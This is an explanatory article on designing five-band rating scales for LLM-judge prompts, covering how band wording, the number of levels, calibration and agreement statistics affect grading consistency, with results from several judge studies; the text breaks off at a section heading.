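# Five-band rating scales in LLM judge prompts: how band descriptions and the number of levels affect grading consistency

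## What a five-band judge prompt contains

A five-band rating scale has five quality levels, each with its own description. A grader picks the level that best fits a piece of work. Schools and employers have long used such scales, and developers of AI systems now use them with a large language model (LLM) as the grader. They send the model an answer and the five descriptions, the model picks a level, and software converts that level to a number, often 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The number of levels and their wording can both affect how consistent the grades are. "Consistent" has several meanings, and grades that are consistent in one sense may not be in another.

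A language model that grades in this way is called an LLM judge, or judge for short, and is usually an ordinary model with a grading prompt. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page for Amazon Bedrock, *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge*, calls the model under test the "generator model" and the judge the "evaluator model". The evaluator returns a score and an explanation for each answer. Developers use judges for work that no simple program can check, such as whether a summary is fair to its source. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on software for this kind of grading, calls LLM judges the default approach to evaluating generated text at scale.

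A judge can grade one answer at a time or compare two. *Prompt-based judges*, a guide from the data-platform company Databricks, has examples of both. Its comparison prompt also has five choices, from a strong preference for answer A (−1.0) through a tie (0.0) to a strong preference for answer B (1.0), but those numbers measure the gap between two answers, so a tie can mean that both are excellent or both are useless. A developer can average the grades of single answers or compare them with a pass mark or last month's grades. Single grading also takes fewer judgments, since ten answers need only ten grades but form 45 pairs. However, the judge has no second answer to measure against, so its standard has to come from the prompt or the model's own tendencies. This is why the descriptions of the levels matter so much.

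### A complete prompt and its parts

Here is a short prompt for one quality, the support that a source gives to the claims in an answer:

```
You are a careful fact-checker.

Read the source and the answer below. Judge only how far the
source supports the factual claims in the answer. Ignore style,
length and anything the answer leaves out. A claim is supported if
the source states it or plainly implies it.

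Choose the one description that fits:

A five-band judge prompt lists five scores and describes the answer that should receive each one. For example, a prompt for grading whether an answer's claims are supported might assign 1.00 if every claim has support, 0.75 if every main claim has support but some minor detail does not, 0.50 if at least one main claim has support and at least one does not, 0.25 if no main claim has support but some minor detail does, and 0.00 if no claim has support.

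Under the prompt's instructions, the judge writes "not applicable" if the answer makes no factual claims. The judge explains its choice in two sentences, then writes the value on a line of its own.

Source: {source}
Answer: {answer}
```

The criterion is the quality being judged, which here is factual support. Each of the five numbered lines is a band, with a band value (such as 0.75) and a band description (the text beside it). The criterion and the band descriptions make up the rubric. Each time software calls the judge, it replaces the words in braces at the bottom of the prompt with a real source and answer.

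AWS's *Create a prompt for a custom metric* lists four parts in a recommended order: role definition, task description, "criterion and rubric", and input variables. The role is optional. AWS calls the task description the most important part and recommends at least 15 words for it. The input variables must come last, because the judge may not evaluate correctly if more instructions follow them. AWS also asks developers to enter the rating scale separately from the prompt, as a list of values with labels of at most five words, so that Bedrock can add its own formatting instructions and read the grade reliably. These labels must exactly match the ones in the prompt.

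The example prompt also tells the judge to ignore style and omissions, which keeps other criteria out of the grade. Rao and Callison-Burch go further and send each criterion to the judge in a separate call, because a judge that scores several qualities at once tends to let its view of one affect its score for another. The "not applicable" option covers cases where the question makes no sense for the answer. Without it, an answer with no claims could land at the top or the bottom of the scale, depending on how the judge reads "every claim" and "no claim". The prompt asks for the explanation before the value because a language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the grade only if it comes first. The explanation may still not be a true account of how the model reached the grade, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against treating it as a substitute for human review.

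### Two meanings of granularity

The granularity of a rating scale is the number of distinct scores it allows. A yes/no question has a granularity of 2, the prompt above has 5, and a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 has 101.

The literature on rubrics also uses "granularity" in another sense. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, uses "evaluation granularity" to mean the way a rubric divides quality into criteria. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into minimal yes/no propositions. A checklist of twenty yes/no questions is therefore about as fine as a rubric can get in this sense, even though each question has the coarsest possible scale. The twenty answers can add up to 21 different totals,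 the same number as five criteria with five bands each. To interpret a claim that "finer granularity" helps or hurts a judge, one therefore needs to know whether the experimenters changed the division into criteria or the number of scores. From here on, "granularity" refers only to the number of scores.

### Where the format comes from

The practice of giving five verbal options evenly spaced numbers goes back to the psychologist Rensis Likert, who published a technique for measuring attitudes in 1932. People read a statement and chose one of five responses, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, a follow-up by Likert, Roslow and Murphy with American college and high-school students, describes the scoring. The most favourable response counts 5, the least favourable counts 1, and a person's score is the sum over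 all the statements. Louis Thurstone's older method needed a group of judges to place every statement on a scale beforehand. Likert, Roslow and Murphy found that their simpler scoring was more reliable on all ten scales they tried, after adjusting for the number of statements. The numbers 1 to 5 were a convenience, but totals based on them correlate +.99 with totals from a more elaborate statistical weighting, according to *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction*.

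A five-band judge prompt differs from a Likert scale in two ways, although software companies often call any five-level scale by that name. Likert's subjects reported their own attitudes, using the same five response words for every statement, whereas a judge matches somebody else's work to descriptions written for the purpose. More importantly for consistency, the attitude scales usually had 18 to 22 statements, so a small change in one response hardly affected the total. A judge prompt often produces a single choice per criterion, so an error of one band changes the grade by 0.25.

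The practice of putting descriptions of performance beside the numbers on a scale came from personnel management. Behaviourally anchored rating scales, which P. C. Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed in the early 1960s, typically have five to nine points and tie them to examples of good, middling and poor conduct at work. Sprecher (1965) applied the idea to engineers in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*. The concrete examples were meant to make ratings less subjective, but an early test had mixed results. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, raters used both a Smith-and-Kendall scale and a simpler one with numerical anchors. With the behavioural scale, raters agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident, but with the simpler scale they were less lenient and better at telling apart the people they were rating.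 The behavioural scale may have done worse on those two measures partly because it came from a different workplace, so the raters had no hand in writing it and some examples may not have fitted. These were human raters, and the result may not carry over to language models.

The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a set of criteria with a description of performance at each level. The closest precedent for the prompt above is a teacher's grid for grading essays, with rows for argument and evidence and columns from weak to excellent. Each judge prompt corresponds to one row of that grid.

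### The format in current software

The Databricks guide includes a five-level scale with exactly the values at issue here. The judge reads a customer's request and an agent's response and rates the customer's likely satisfaction:

| Label | Value | Description |
|---|---|---|
| very_satisfied | 1.0 | Response exceeds expectations with exceptional service |
| satisfied | 0.75 | Response meets expectations adequately |
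| neutral | 0.5 | Response is acceptable but unremarkable |
| dissatisfied | 0.25 | Response fails to meet basic expectations |
| very_dissatisfied | 0.0 | Response is unhelpful or problematic |

Unlike the fact-checking prompt above, this one contains no numbers. The developer writes the labels and descriptions into the prompt and supplies the number for each label separately. The judge picks a label, and the software returns the matching number and stores the label and the judge's explanation. According to Databricks, numbers let a team watch an average rise from 0.6 to 0.8 or set an alert for when it drops, whereas labels alone show only the share of responses in each category, such as 40% "good" and 60% "poor".

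Microsoft Azure's *Custom prompt judges*, a newer version of the same guide, marks the function behind this example, `custom_prompt_judge()`, as deprecated from version 3.4.0 of MLflow, the open-source toolkit it belongs to, and recommends `make_judge()` instead. Judges can still use a scale after this change. For those that return numbers, MLflow's *Custom Judges* advises developers to state the scoring range and what each score means.

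Amazon Bedrock has a ready-made five-level prompt for faithfulness, the criterion closest to the fact-checking example. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* prints the prompts Bedrock uses with that judge model. In the faithfulness prompt, the judge must choose one of five short phrases for how much of the answer is faithful: none of it, some, about half, most or all. Bedrock scores these from 0 to 4, in that order. The prompt doesn't describe the levels any further, but the logical-coherence prompt on the same page does describe its own. Its "Generally yes" level, for instance, is for an answer that has small reasoning issues but argues its main point well. For faithfulness, AWS also specifies that an evasive response containing no information counts as faithful.

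AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* contains a variant for answers built on retrieved documents. Its labels run from "none is present in context" to "all is present in the context", and AWS instructs the judge to disregard missing information, untruthful answers and grammar. Bedrock displays the 0-to-4 scores normalized to run from 0 to 1, according to AWS's *New RAG evaluation and LLM-as-a-judge capabilities in Amazon Bedrock*. If Bedrock simply divides by 4, the five labels become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the same values as in the Databricks scale.

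Five levels is a common choice in these products, but the number varies. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, AWS grades coherence on three levels for answers that draw on retrieved documents and on five for ordinary model answers. It grades helpfulness on six levels for answers that draw on retrieved documents and on seven for ordinary ones.

### What it means for grades to be consistent

Someone who wants "reliable" grades from a judge may want any of four things.

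- **Repeatability** is how closely the same judge, given the same prompt and answer again, reproduces its grade. It is not automatic, because language models usually pick their words partly at random.
- **Inter-judge agreement** is how closely different judge models grade the same answers.
- **Human agreement** is how closely a judge's grades match those of human graders.
- **Discrimination** is the ability of the grades to separate better answers from worse ones.

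A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a judge that gives every answer 0.75 is perfectly repeatable, and a second judge that does the same would always agree with it, but their grades would be useless for choosing between two answers.

The statistics that researchers report differ in much the same way, and a small example shows how. Two judges grade four answers on the five-band scale, and judge B always lands one band below judge A:

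| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Judge B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Both judges put the answers in the same order with the same gaps between grades, so the correlation between their grades is 1.0. Pearson's correlation, which uses the grades themselves, and Spearman's, which uses only their ranks, both give this value. Exact agreement, the share of answers that receive an identical grade, is zero. The two judges pick the same best answer, but with a pass mark of 0.75, judge A passes two answers and judge B passes one.

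The other common statistics fall between these extremes. Exact agreement is high only when grades are identical, and it treats a miss of one band like a miss of four. Weighted kappa is high when two judges' grades lie closer together than chance would bring them, with larger misses costing more. Its formula is

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every grade from judge A with every grade from judge B, regardless of which answers the grades belong to. If disagreement is measured as the squared distance in bands, the observed disagreement in the example is 1 and the chance figure is 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. With unsquared distances, the same grades give a kappa of only 0.33. A "weighted kappa" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state their weights.

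Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but its chance figure comes from pooling all the grades, regardless of who gave them. Alpha is high when grades of the same answer are much closer together than grades drawn at random from that pool. Unlike the usual weighted kappa, it can handle more than two judges and missing grades. With squared distances, alpha is also 0.71 here.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in the grades into a part that comes from real differences between the answers and parts that come from the judges:

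ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between judges + leftover variance)

It is high when scores vary much more between answers than between judges of the same answer. In the example, it is 0.77. A "consistency" version leaves the variance between judges out of the denominator, so a uniformly strict judge doesn't lower it. That version is 1.0 here.

The ICC depends on the answers as well as on the judges. If the four answers had been more alike, so that judge A gave 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and judge B was again one band lower each time, the first version of the ICC would fall from 0.77 to 0.40, even though the judges would be exactly as far apart as before. An experimenter who picks a mixture of excellent and very poor answers will therefore get a higher ICC than one who picks answers of similar quality, even with the same judges and prompt. Kappa and alpha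 shift for the same reason. When every grade is identical, all three are undefined, because they come out as zero divided by zero, although exact agreement is 100%.

Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on four criteria with ordered levels, including helpfulness and naturalness, and compared its grades with synthetic reference labels. Depending on the criterion, the judge matched the label exactly in 38 to 58% of cases and was within one level in 85 to 93%. Spearman correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. The judge therefore looks poor by exact agreement but rather good by the other two measures.

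## Writing the descriptions of the bands

In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini-3-Flash's errors were usually only one level from the reference label. Such an error puts an answer on the wrong side of a single boundary, so most of a rubric writer's effort is best spent on the wording that separates neighbouring bands. A sensible order is to choose one quality, describe the two ends, draw the boundaries, check that every answer fits exactly one band, and then add rules and examples for the awkward cases. Most of this advice rests on reasoning and on the errors judges make, and few experiments change only the wording.

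### From one quality to five bands

A scale should measure one quality, because a judge that weighs two has to decide how much each counts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a five-level "correctness" scale that covers both factual errors and missing facts, adapted from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot replies. An answer with no errors that leaves out half of what the user needed has no obvious place on this scale. The second-highest level allows only minor omissions, and the middle level is for "a mix of correct and incorrect or missing content". *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a prompt for grading simplified sentences. When the judge grades preservation of meaning, it must ignore simplicity and fluency "except where they alter meaning".

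The top and bottom bands come next because they set the range that the other three divide. They should describe the best and worst answers the judge is likely to see. If the top band describes a perfect answer and the bottom band describes gibberish, and the model under test produces neither, the judge can use only three bands.

Each boundary between bands should depend on something a reader can point to in the answer, so that if two graders disagree, either can settle the matter by quoting a passage. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) uses a scale from a public benchmark for the logic of short stories. A story scores 4 if it makes sense "except one or two things", which graders could list. It scores 3 if it "roughly makes sense", which gives graders nothing specific to list and sets no clear limit on the number of flaws. A story with three absurdities would presumably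 score 3, but a story with ten might get the same score.

What a judge can observe depends on the input it receives. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade transcribed remarks that surgeons made to trainees in the operating room, one remark at a time. One of the six criteria was timeliness, with the top score for "immediate, real-time feedback during the action". The judge had no video or timing information, so it had to guess the timing from the words. Two human raters agreed less on timeliness than on any other criterion, with a weighted kappa of 0.44 against 0.67 to 0.79 for the rest. Two other models also agreed only weakly with GPT-4o on timeliness, at 0.38 and 0.26.

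The bands then need a check for gaps and overlaps, and for a rubric with two ingredients a small table is enough. The fact-checking prompt with the values 0 to 1 separates main claims from minor details, and a source may support all, some or none of each:

| | All minor details have support | Some do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main claims have support | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Some do | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
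| None do | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Although every cell in the table holds one value, the bands don't cover answers without a main claim. Suppose an answer consists of two minor details, one with support and one without. Because it has no main claims, it is true both that all of them have support and that none of them do, so the answer fits 0.75 and 0.25 equally well. An extra rule can fix this by counting every claim as a main claim when none stands out. The answer then gets 0.50.

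Writers usually discover which rules they need by grading real answers. One criterion in Rao and Callison-Burch's material is whether a chat reply makes good use of a fact the speaker was given, but three of the sampled conversations had no such fact. The human raters passed all 18 replies in those conversations, while each of three LLM judges failed 12 or 13 of them. The criterion has no rule for this case, and both readings are defensible. A general tie-break such as "if in doubt, choose the lower band" may also make grades more uniform, but it makes them stricter because every borderline answer loses 0.25.

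Examples help most where the judge and people disagree. Kocielnik and colleagues had two raters with surgical knowledge grade a practice set of remarks. When both raters agreed on a score that differed from GPT-4o's, the researchers added the remark to the rubric as an example, with at most two new examples per described level. Examples can also conflict with the descriptions. In the same rubric, the top score for encouraging reflection is for "strong, open-ended reflective guidance", and one of its examples is "What's the next step?" The question "What went wrong there?" illustrates the middle score. Many readers would probably swap the two.

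### A vague scale and a checkable one

Suppose that a company wants to grade the grammar of its customer-support emails. A first draft of the scale might look like this:

```
1.00  No grammatical errors
0.75  Few grammatical errors
0.50  Some grammatical errors
0.25  Many grammatical errors
0.00  Grammatical errors throughout
```

The judge receives this email:

> Thank you for your message. We sent your refund on Monday. It usually take three to five working days to arrive. Your bank may hold it for longer over a holiday. Please write to us again if you have not received it by Friday. We will then contact the bank. You not need to return the faulty lamp. We are sorry for the trouble.

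Two of the eight sentences contain an error. Two is a small number, so "few" fits and the grade is 0.75. But a quarter of the sentences are wrong, which is a lot for a business email, so "some" fits as well and the grade is 0.50. Nothing in the draft favours either reading, and a judge could take one today and the other tomorrow. Here is a version that leaves less to interpretation:

```
Count the sentences that contain at least one grammatical error.
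An error is a wrong verb form, a missing or extra word, or a wrong
word order in standard written English. Ignore spelling,
punctuation and style. Count a sentence once, however many errors
it contains. If you are unsure whether something is an error, do
not count it.
```

A five-band scale can define each score by the share of sentences that contain an error. A score of 1.00 means no sentence contains an error; 0.75 means at least one does, but fewer than one in five; 0.50 means at least one in five do, but fewer than half; 0.25 means at least half do, but not all; and 0.00 means every sentence does.

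List the sentences that contain an error, then choose a value.
```

Two sentences in eight is 25%, so the email gets 0.50. The bands can't overlap or leave gaps, because they divide a single number. Anyone who doubts the grade can also use the list to see which sentences the judge counted.

Borderline cases remain. A judge that overlooks "You not need" finds one faulty sentence in eight, or 12.5%, and gives 0.75. The scale also weighs errors only by how many sentences they affect, so a missing "not" that reversed the meaning of the email could lower its grade by only one band. Checkable wording often increases agreement by leaving something out, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the grade is for.

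The cut-offs are arbitrary too. If the company moved the first one from a fifth to a third, every careful grader would give this email 0.75 instead of 0.50. The graders would agree with each other as well as before, and only the strictness of the scale would change. A change in wording can therefore raise or lower a judge's grades without making them more consistent, so an experiment on wording has to separate changes in strictness from changes in consistency.

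### How judges handled observable and vague levels

Rao and Callison-Burch's study is the closest thing to a field test of observable wording, although they designed it to test whether "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, could replace LLM judges. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the cheaper LLMs: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judges received the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, with identical criterion wording and no worked examples. The answers came from seven public benchmarks with human grades, divided into nine panels. The percentages below show how often each judge exactly matched the human grade, and the last column shows how often one human rater matched the rounded average of the others.

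| Panel | What the judges graded | Levels | Three LLM judges | Jev | Decider | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Students' chemistry answers | 2 | 76–79% | 81% | 80% | – |
| HealthBench | Chatbot replies on health | 2 | 70–80% | 77% | 75% | – |
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 5 | 14–30% | 13% | 47% | 51% |
| FED-Turn | Single chatbot turns | 3 | 58–61% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
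| FED-Dialogue | Whole chatbot dialogues | 3 | 47–57% | 49% | 41% | 65% |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot replies | 5 | 39–55% | 49% | 63% | – |
| LFQA | Long answers to lay questions | 3–4 | 65–72% | 69% | 70% | 55% |
| USR-TC | Replies in chats about given facts | 3 | 59–66% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| USR-PC | Replies in chats with a persona | 3 | 58–61% | 56% | 58% | 73% |

The decision models were reasonable substitutes for the LLM judges. Each did significantly worse than an LLM judge in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, while the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. On all seven panels with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human grades. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of those panels and found that the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Judges can therefore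 agree with each other because they misread the scale in the same way.

The ELLIPSE essays offer the most direct comparison of wordings. Learners of English in grades 8 to 12 wrote them, and two trained raters scored each essay on six traits. The levels for cohesion describe things that a reader can find on the page, such as the sequence of ideas, repetitive linking devices, and "reference and transitional words". The levels for grammar differ only in how many errors they allow: "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", and "few or no". Jev and the three LLM judges matched the human grade for cohesion in 36 to 45% of essays, close to a human rater's 45%. For grammar they matched it in 0.4 to 19%, compared with 50% for a human rater, and their grades averaged one to two levels too low.

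For example, both raters put one essay's grammar at level 2, while Jev and the LLM judges all put it at level 1. Gemini's explanation was that virtually every clause contained errors, which fits the word "throughout". But the scale doesn't specify how many errors separate "throughout" from "many". The raters had presumably learned from their training what a typical learner's essay looks like, while the judges had only the scale's wording.

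Much of the problem was that the judges graded too harshly. Averaged over the six traits, Jev's grades had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the raters' average, about the same as the correlation between the two raters. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every grade by one level after the fact, exact agreement for Jev and the LLM judges rose from 13–30% to 47–60%, which is about the human level. The judges also spread their grades too narrowly, and their weighted kappa stayed below the human figure even after the shift.

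Rao and Callison-Burch warn that their data can't show that observable wording improved the cohesion grades, because they never rewrote a level description and the six traits differ in other ways. For example, ordering the traits by the length of their criterion sentences also puts them in order of Jev's accuracy, even though the sentences differ by at most nine words. Length is unlikely to be the cause, but with only six traits, such a match can easily arise by chance. The criterion sentences also equate level 5 with "native-like facility", which may have led the judges to hold learners to a native speaker's standard. Nearly half of the human grades fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up, which accounts for about 0.23 levels of Jev's shortfall.

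The Decider fits the theory least well. It received the same vague grammar levels and no examples, yet it matched the human grade for grammar in 41% of essays. It did best on syntax rather than cohesion. Nothing in its disclosed training data explains the result, so vague quantifiers evidently don't make every judge fail. Rao and Callison-Burch propose testing the theory properly by regrading the essays with sample essays for each level and a grammar scale that names observable features and drops the reference to native speakers.

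On HelpSteer2, the judges agreed with people much more about verbosity (weighted kappa of 0.58 to 0.69) than about the other three attributes (at most 0.33). The verbosity levels are vague (the middle one is "a moderate, middling level of detail"), but verbosity is easy to see, which may matter more than exact boundaries between levels. The two USR panels use an identical three-level description of an engaging reply, yet Jev and the LLM judges graded 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters on USR-PC and at most 0.31 below them on USR-TC. The raters gave the top level in 59% of their USR-PC ratings and 35% of their USR-TC ratings, so they may have judged each reply against the others in its set. A description can convey that kind of standard only if it includes examples from the set.

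### A top band that judges rarely award

The top level for factual accuracy on LFQA is for an answer that is "entirely accurate" and that a reader can rely on as a trusted source. The human grade was at this level for 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it graded. Two of the answers contained false statements, one that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes and the other that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. In each case, two of the three human raters chose the top level. Jev and all three LLM judges chose "partially accurate", two levels lower, which was correct by the wording of the scale. The LLM judges gave the false statement as their reason.

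Judges also rarely gave high levels on other scales without such absolute wording. Human graders put 36% of the ELLIPSE trait scores at levels 4 and 5, while neither Jev nor any of the LLM judges put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot tell whether the judges were reading the texts literally or tend to avoid high levels. The Decider was again an exception, giving the top level for accuracy to 70 of the 117 LFQA answers it graded.

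If the top band's description uses a word such as "entirely", one small slip will probably keep an answer out of that band. That may be right for medical advice. If the judge should follow the standard of people who forgive small slips, the description has to allow for them, for instance with "contains no error that would change what the reader does". This choice mainly affects how severe the grading is, but the more tolerant wording could also help separate good answers from mediocre ones if the strict wording had put both in the same band.

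### Describing only some of the levels

Writers don't have to describe every level. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to grade research papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from 1 to 10, and described only six of the scores:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strong reject |
| 3 | Reject, not good enough |
| 5 | Marginally below acceptance |
| 6 | Marginally above acceptance |
| 8 | Accept, good paper |
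| 10 | Strong accept |

Each description also has a short explanation, such as "major weaknesses outweigh contributions" for a 3. The judge may use 2, 4, 7 or 9 for a paper that falls between two descriptions. Scores 5 and 6 both have descriptions and there is no whole number between them, so the judge has no intermediate score at the boundary that matters most, between rejection and acceptance.

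A five-band scale can describe only 0, 0.5 and 1 and leave 0.25 and 0.75 for answers in between. The writer then has fewer descriptions to get wrong and doesn't need to invent a difference between "good" and "very good". But the judge has to decide, with no wording to guide it, how far an answer must fall short of the top description to count as in between. The scale still has four boundaries, and each has a description on only one side.

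Zhao and colleagues used several other formats in the same experiments. Their helpfulness prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, and their toxicity prompt describes all ten scores from 0 to 9. To rate simplified sentences, they divided a scale of 0 to 100 into six ranges, such as 61–80 for "solid performance with minor issues", and let the judge pick any whole number in a range. They were studying how to combine the scores of several judges and did not compare the formats, so their experiments show that sparse descriptions are workable but not whether they make grading less consistent.

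### Whether more detail helps

Full descriptions take time to write and make every prompt longer, so it matters whether judges grade better with them than with a plain "from 1 to 5". Murugadoss and colleagues tested this in 2024 on eight sets of human-rated texts, from news summaries to short stories and worked reasoning problems, with 34 criteria. Each judge graded the texts from 1 to 5 with three different prompts. The first contained only an instruction to grade the quality of the response. The second added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third added a definition of the criterion and a description of each score. The table shows the average correlation between the judge's grades and human grades.

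| Judge | Quality only | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

For the best judge, naming the criterion helped more than adding all the descriptions. The two smaller models at the bottom of the table did better with the full rubric, and Phi-3 did worse. Murugadoss and colleagues think the stronger models could already interpret a word such as "coherence" well without a description. The full rubric helped more when the criterion was unusual or the task was hard. The average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and from 0.26 to 0.32 on the two sets of short stories, and from 0.35 to 0.39 on reasoning problems. It hardly changed on news summaries and chat replies.

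These models are now old, and the experiment's design limits what we can conclude about bands. The full rubric added a definition and five descriptions at once, so their effects can't be separated. The descriptions came from the benchmarks' own guidelines and included phrases like "roughly makes sense", so the experiment didn't test whether good descriptions help. Correlation also ignores severity, so a rubric that only corrected a judge's strictness would have shown no improvement. The experiment couldn't measure repeatability either, because each grade was the average of 20 responses, which removes most of the random variation that better wording might reduce.

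Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, started from full rubrics and tried to improve on them. They used five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to grade school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest of their five methods, the "single rubric", put the experts' scale with its description of each score into one prompt. The other four changed the rubric or broke it up:

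- In metaprompting, a language model rewrote the rubric with concrete, observable rules, a role for the grader and examples of difficult cases.
- In the list-of-items method, the judge checked each required element in a separate call and the software added up the results.
- In criteria decomposition, a model turned the rubric into a tree of weighted sub-criteria.
- In prompt optimization, a program called DSPy adjusted the instructions to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

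The single rubric did best overall. Dev and colleagues found that metaprompting and prompt optimization often added noise or fitted the synthetic examples too closely. They also found that decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. Checking items one by one had no general advantage, though it may suit small models and long lists of required elements.

In their main result, the judge using the single rubric was on average 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the expert score than weaker or specialized judges, such as GPT-4.1 nano and the open model Prometheus, that received the same kind of prompt. The result therefore measures the benefit of a better judge, not the benefit of grading with a rubric over grading without one.

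The failure of metaprompting matters more for writing better bands, because the rewriting followed much of the usual advice, including observable rules and difficult cases. One likely reason for the poor result is that the experts had graded with the original wording, so a clearer version can still move the judge away from the standard behind their scores. The rewriting also changed several things at once. Dev and colleagues ran each method once, with the models' randomness set to zero, and measured distance from the experts. This design would not have revealed whether a rewritten rubric made grades more repeatable but less accurate.

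### Evidence, calibration and repeated grading

Developers can often easily correct for a judge that is too strict or too lenient without changing the band descriptions. If a judge is always one band too strict, a developer can find this out by comparing its grades with some human grades, then adjust for it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a correction in a longer procedure called RULERS, and reports tests that give some idea of how much the correction contributes.

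RULERS has three stages. First, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. Next, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text. Software checks this evidence where it can. Each trait's score is the sum of its marks divided by the maximum. Four items marked 2, 2, 1 and 1 give 6/8, or 0.75, which corresponds to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Finally, in the calibration stage, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-graded examples converts the trait scores into a grade on the human scale.

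Hong and colleagues also applied the same calibration to the grades from an ordinary prompt that asked for one overall score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, weighted kappa with the human grades was as follows:

| Texts | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompt with calibration | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
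| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone accounted for between a third and a little over half of the improvement. An ordinary prompt gives it only one score per answer, so it can correct the judge's severity and spread but can do little about answers ranked in the wrong order. The rest of the gain is harder to attribute. The checklist and the evidence may have improved the judgments, but calibration in RULERS also uses a separate score for each trait, so it can estimate from the 200 examples how much weight people give each one.

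When Hong and colleagues removed only the evidence requirement, kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.05, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Cited evidence makes a grade much easier to check, but these results only weakly support the idea that it makes the grade better. RULERS also did worse than another method on summaries with both Llama judges.

They also tested consistency more directly, by reversing the order of the criteria or rewording the rubric without changing its meaning. Agreement with people stayed fairly stable under RULERS and tended to shift more when the judge worked from the raw rubric. A fixed checklist may therefore protect against incidental changes in wording. But they compared overall kappas, so individual grades could have changed in ways that cancelled out.

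Kocielnik and colleagues tested repeatability by having GPT-4o grade the same items twice on five-point scales for surgical feedback, with descriptions and examples at 1, 3 and 5. The two runs agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.92 to 1.00 depending on the criterion. However, the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. That setting alone might have produced the same repeatability with a much vaguer prompt, and they did not test a scale without descriptions. Rao and Callison-Burch made a small repeatability check with GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs only at a temperature of 1. Two runs gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 pairs (87%) from the panels with ordered levels. This exact agreement rate can't be compared directly with a kappa, and this check also had no version without descriptions.

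In the surgical study, agreement fell sharply when the researchers changed the judge. With the same rubric and prompt, the open models Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next had average kappas of 0.53 and 0.60 with GPT-4o, although about 90% of their scores were within one point of GPT-4o's. They agreed with GPT-4o most on urgency and on actionability, where the top score is for precise instructions such as "Move your needle holder 2 cm forward." On encouragement, where a judge has to distinguish mild approval from enthusiasm, Mistral's kappa was only 0.25 and Qwen's was 0.55.

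The disagreements had little effect on how well the scores predicted trainees' behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues used each model's six scores to predict whether the trainee changed what they were doing after the remark. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o's scores reached 0.74, and Mistral's and Qwen's both reached 0.73.

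## The numbers attached to the bands

A band's label, such as 0.75, 4, B or "satisfied", affects the grades a judge gives even when the band's meaning stays the same. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 by changing only the labels, and they found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. The largest effects came from scales that nobody would use in practice.

### Turning the scale upside down

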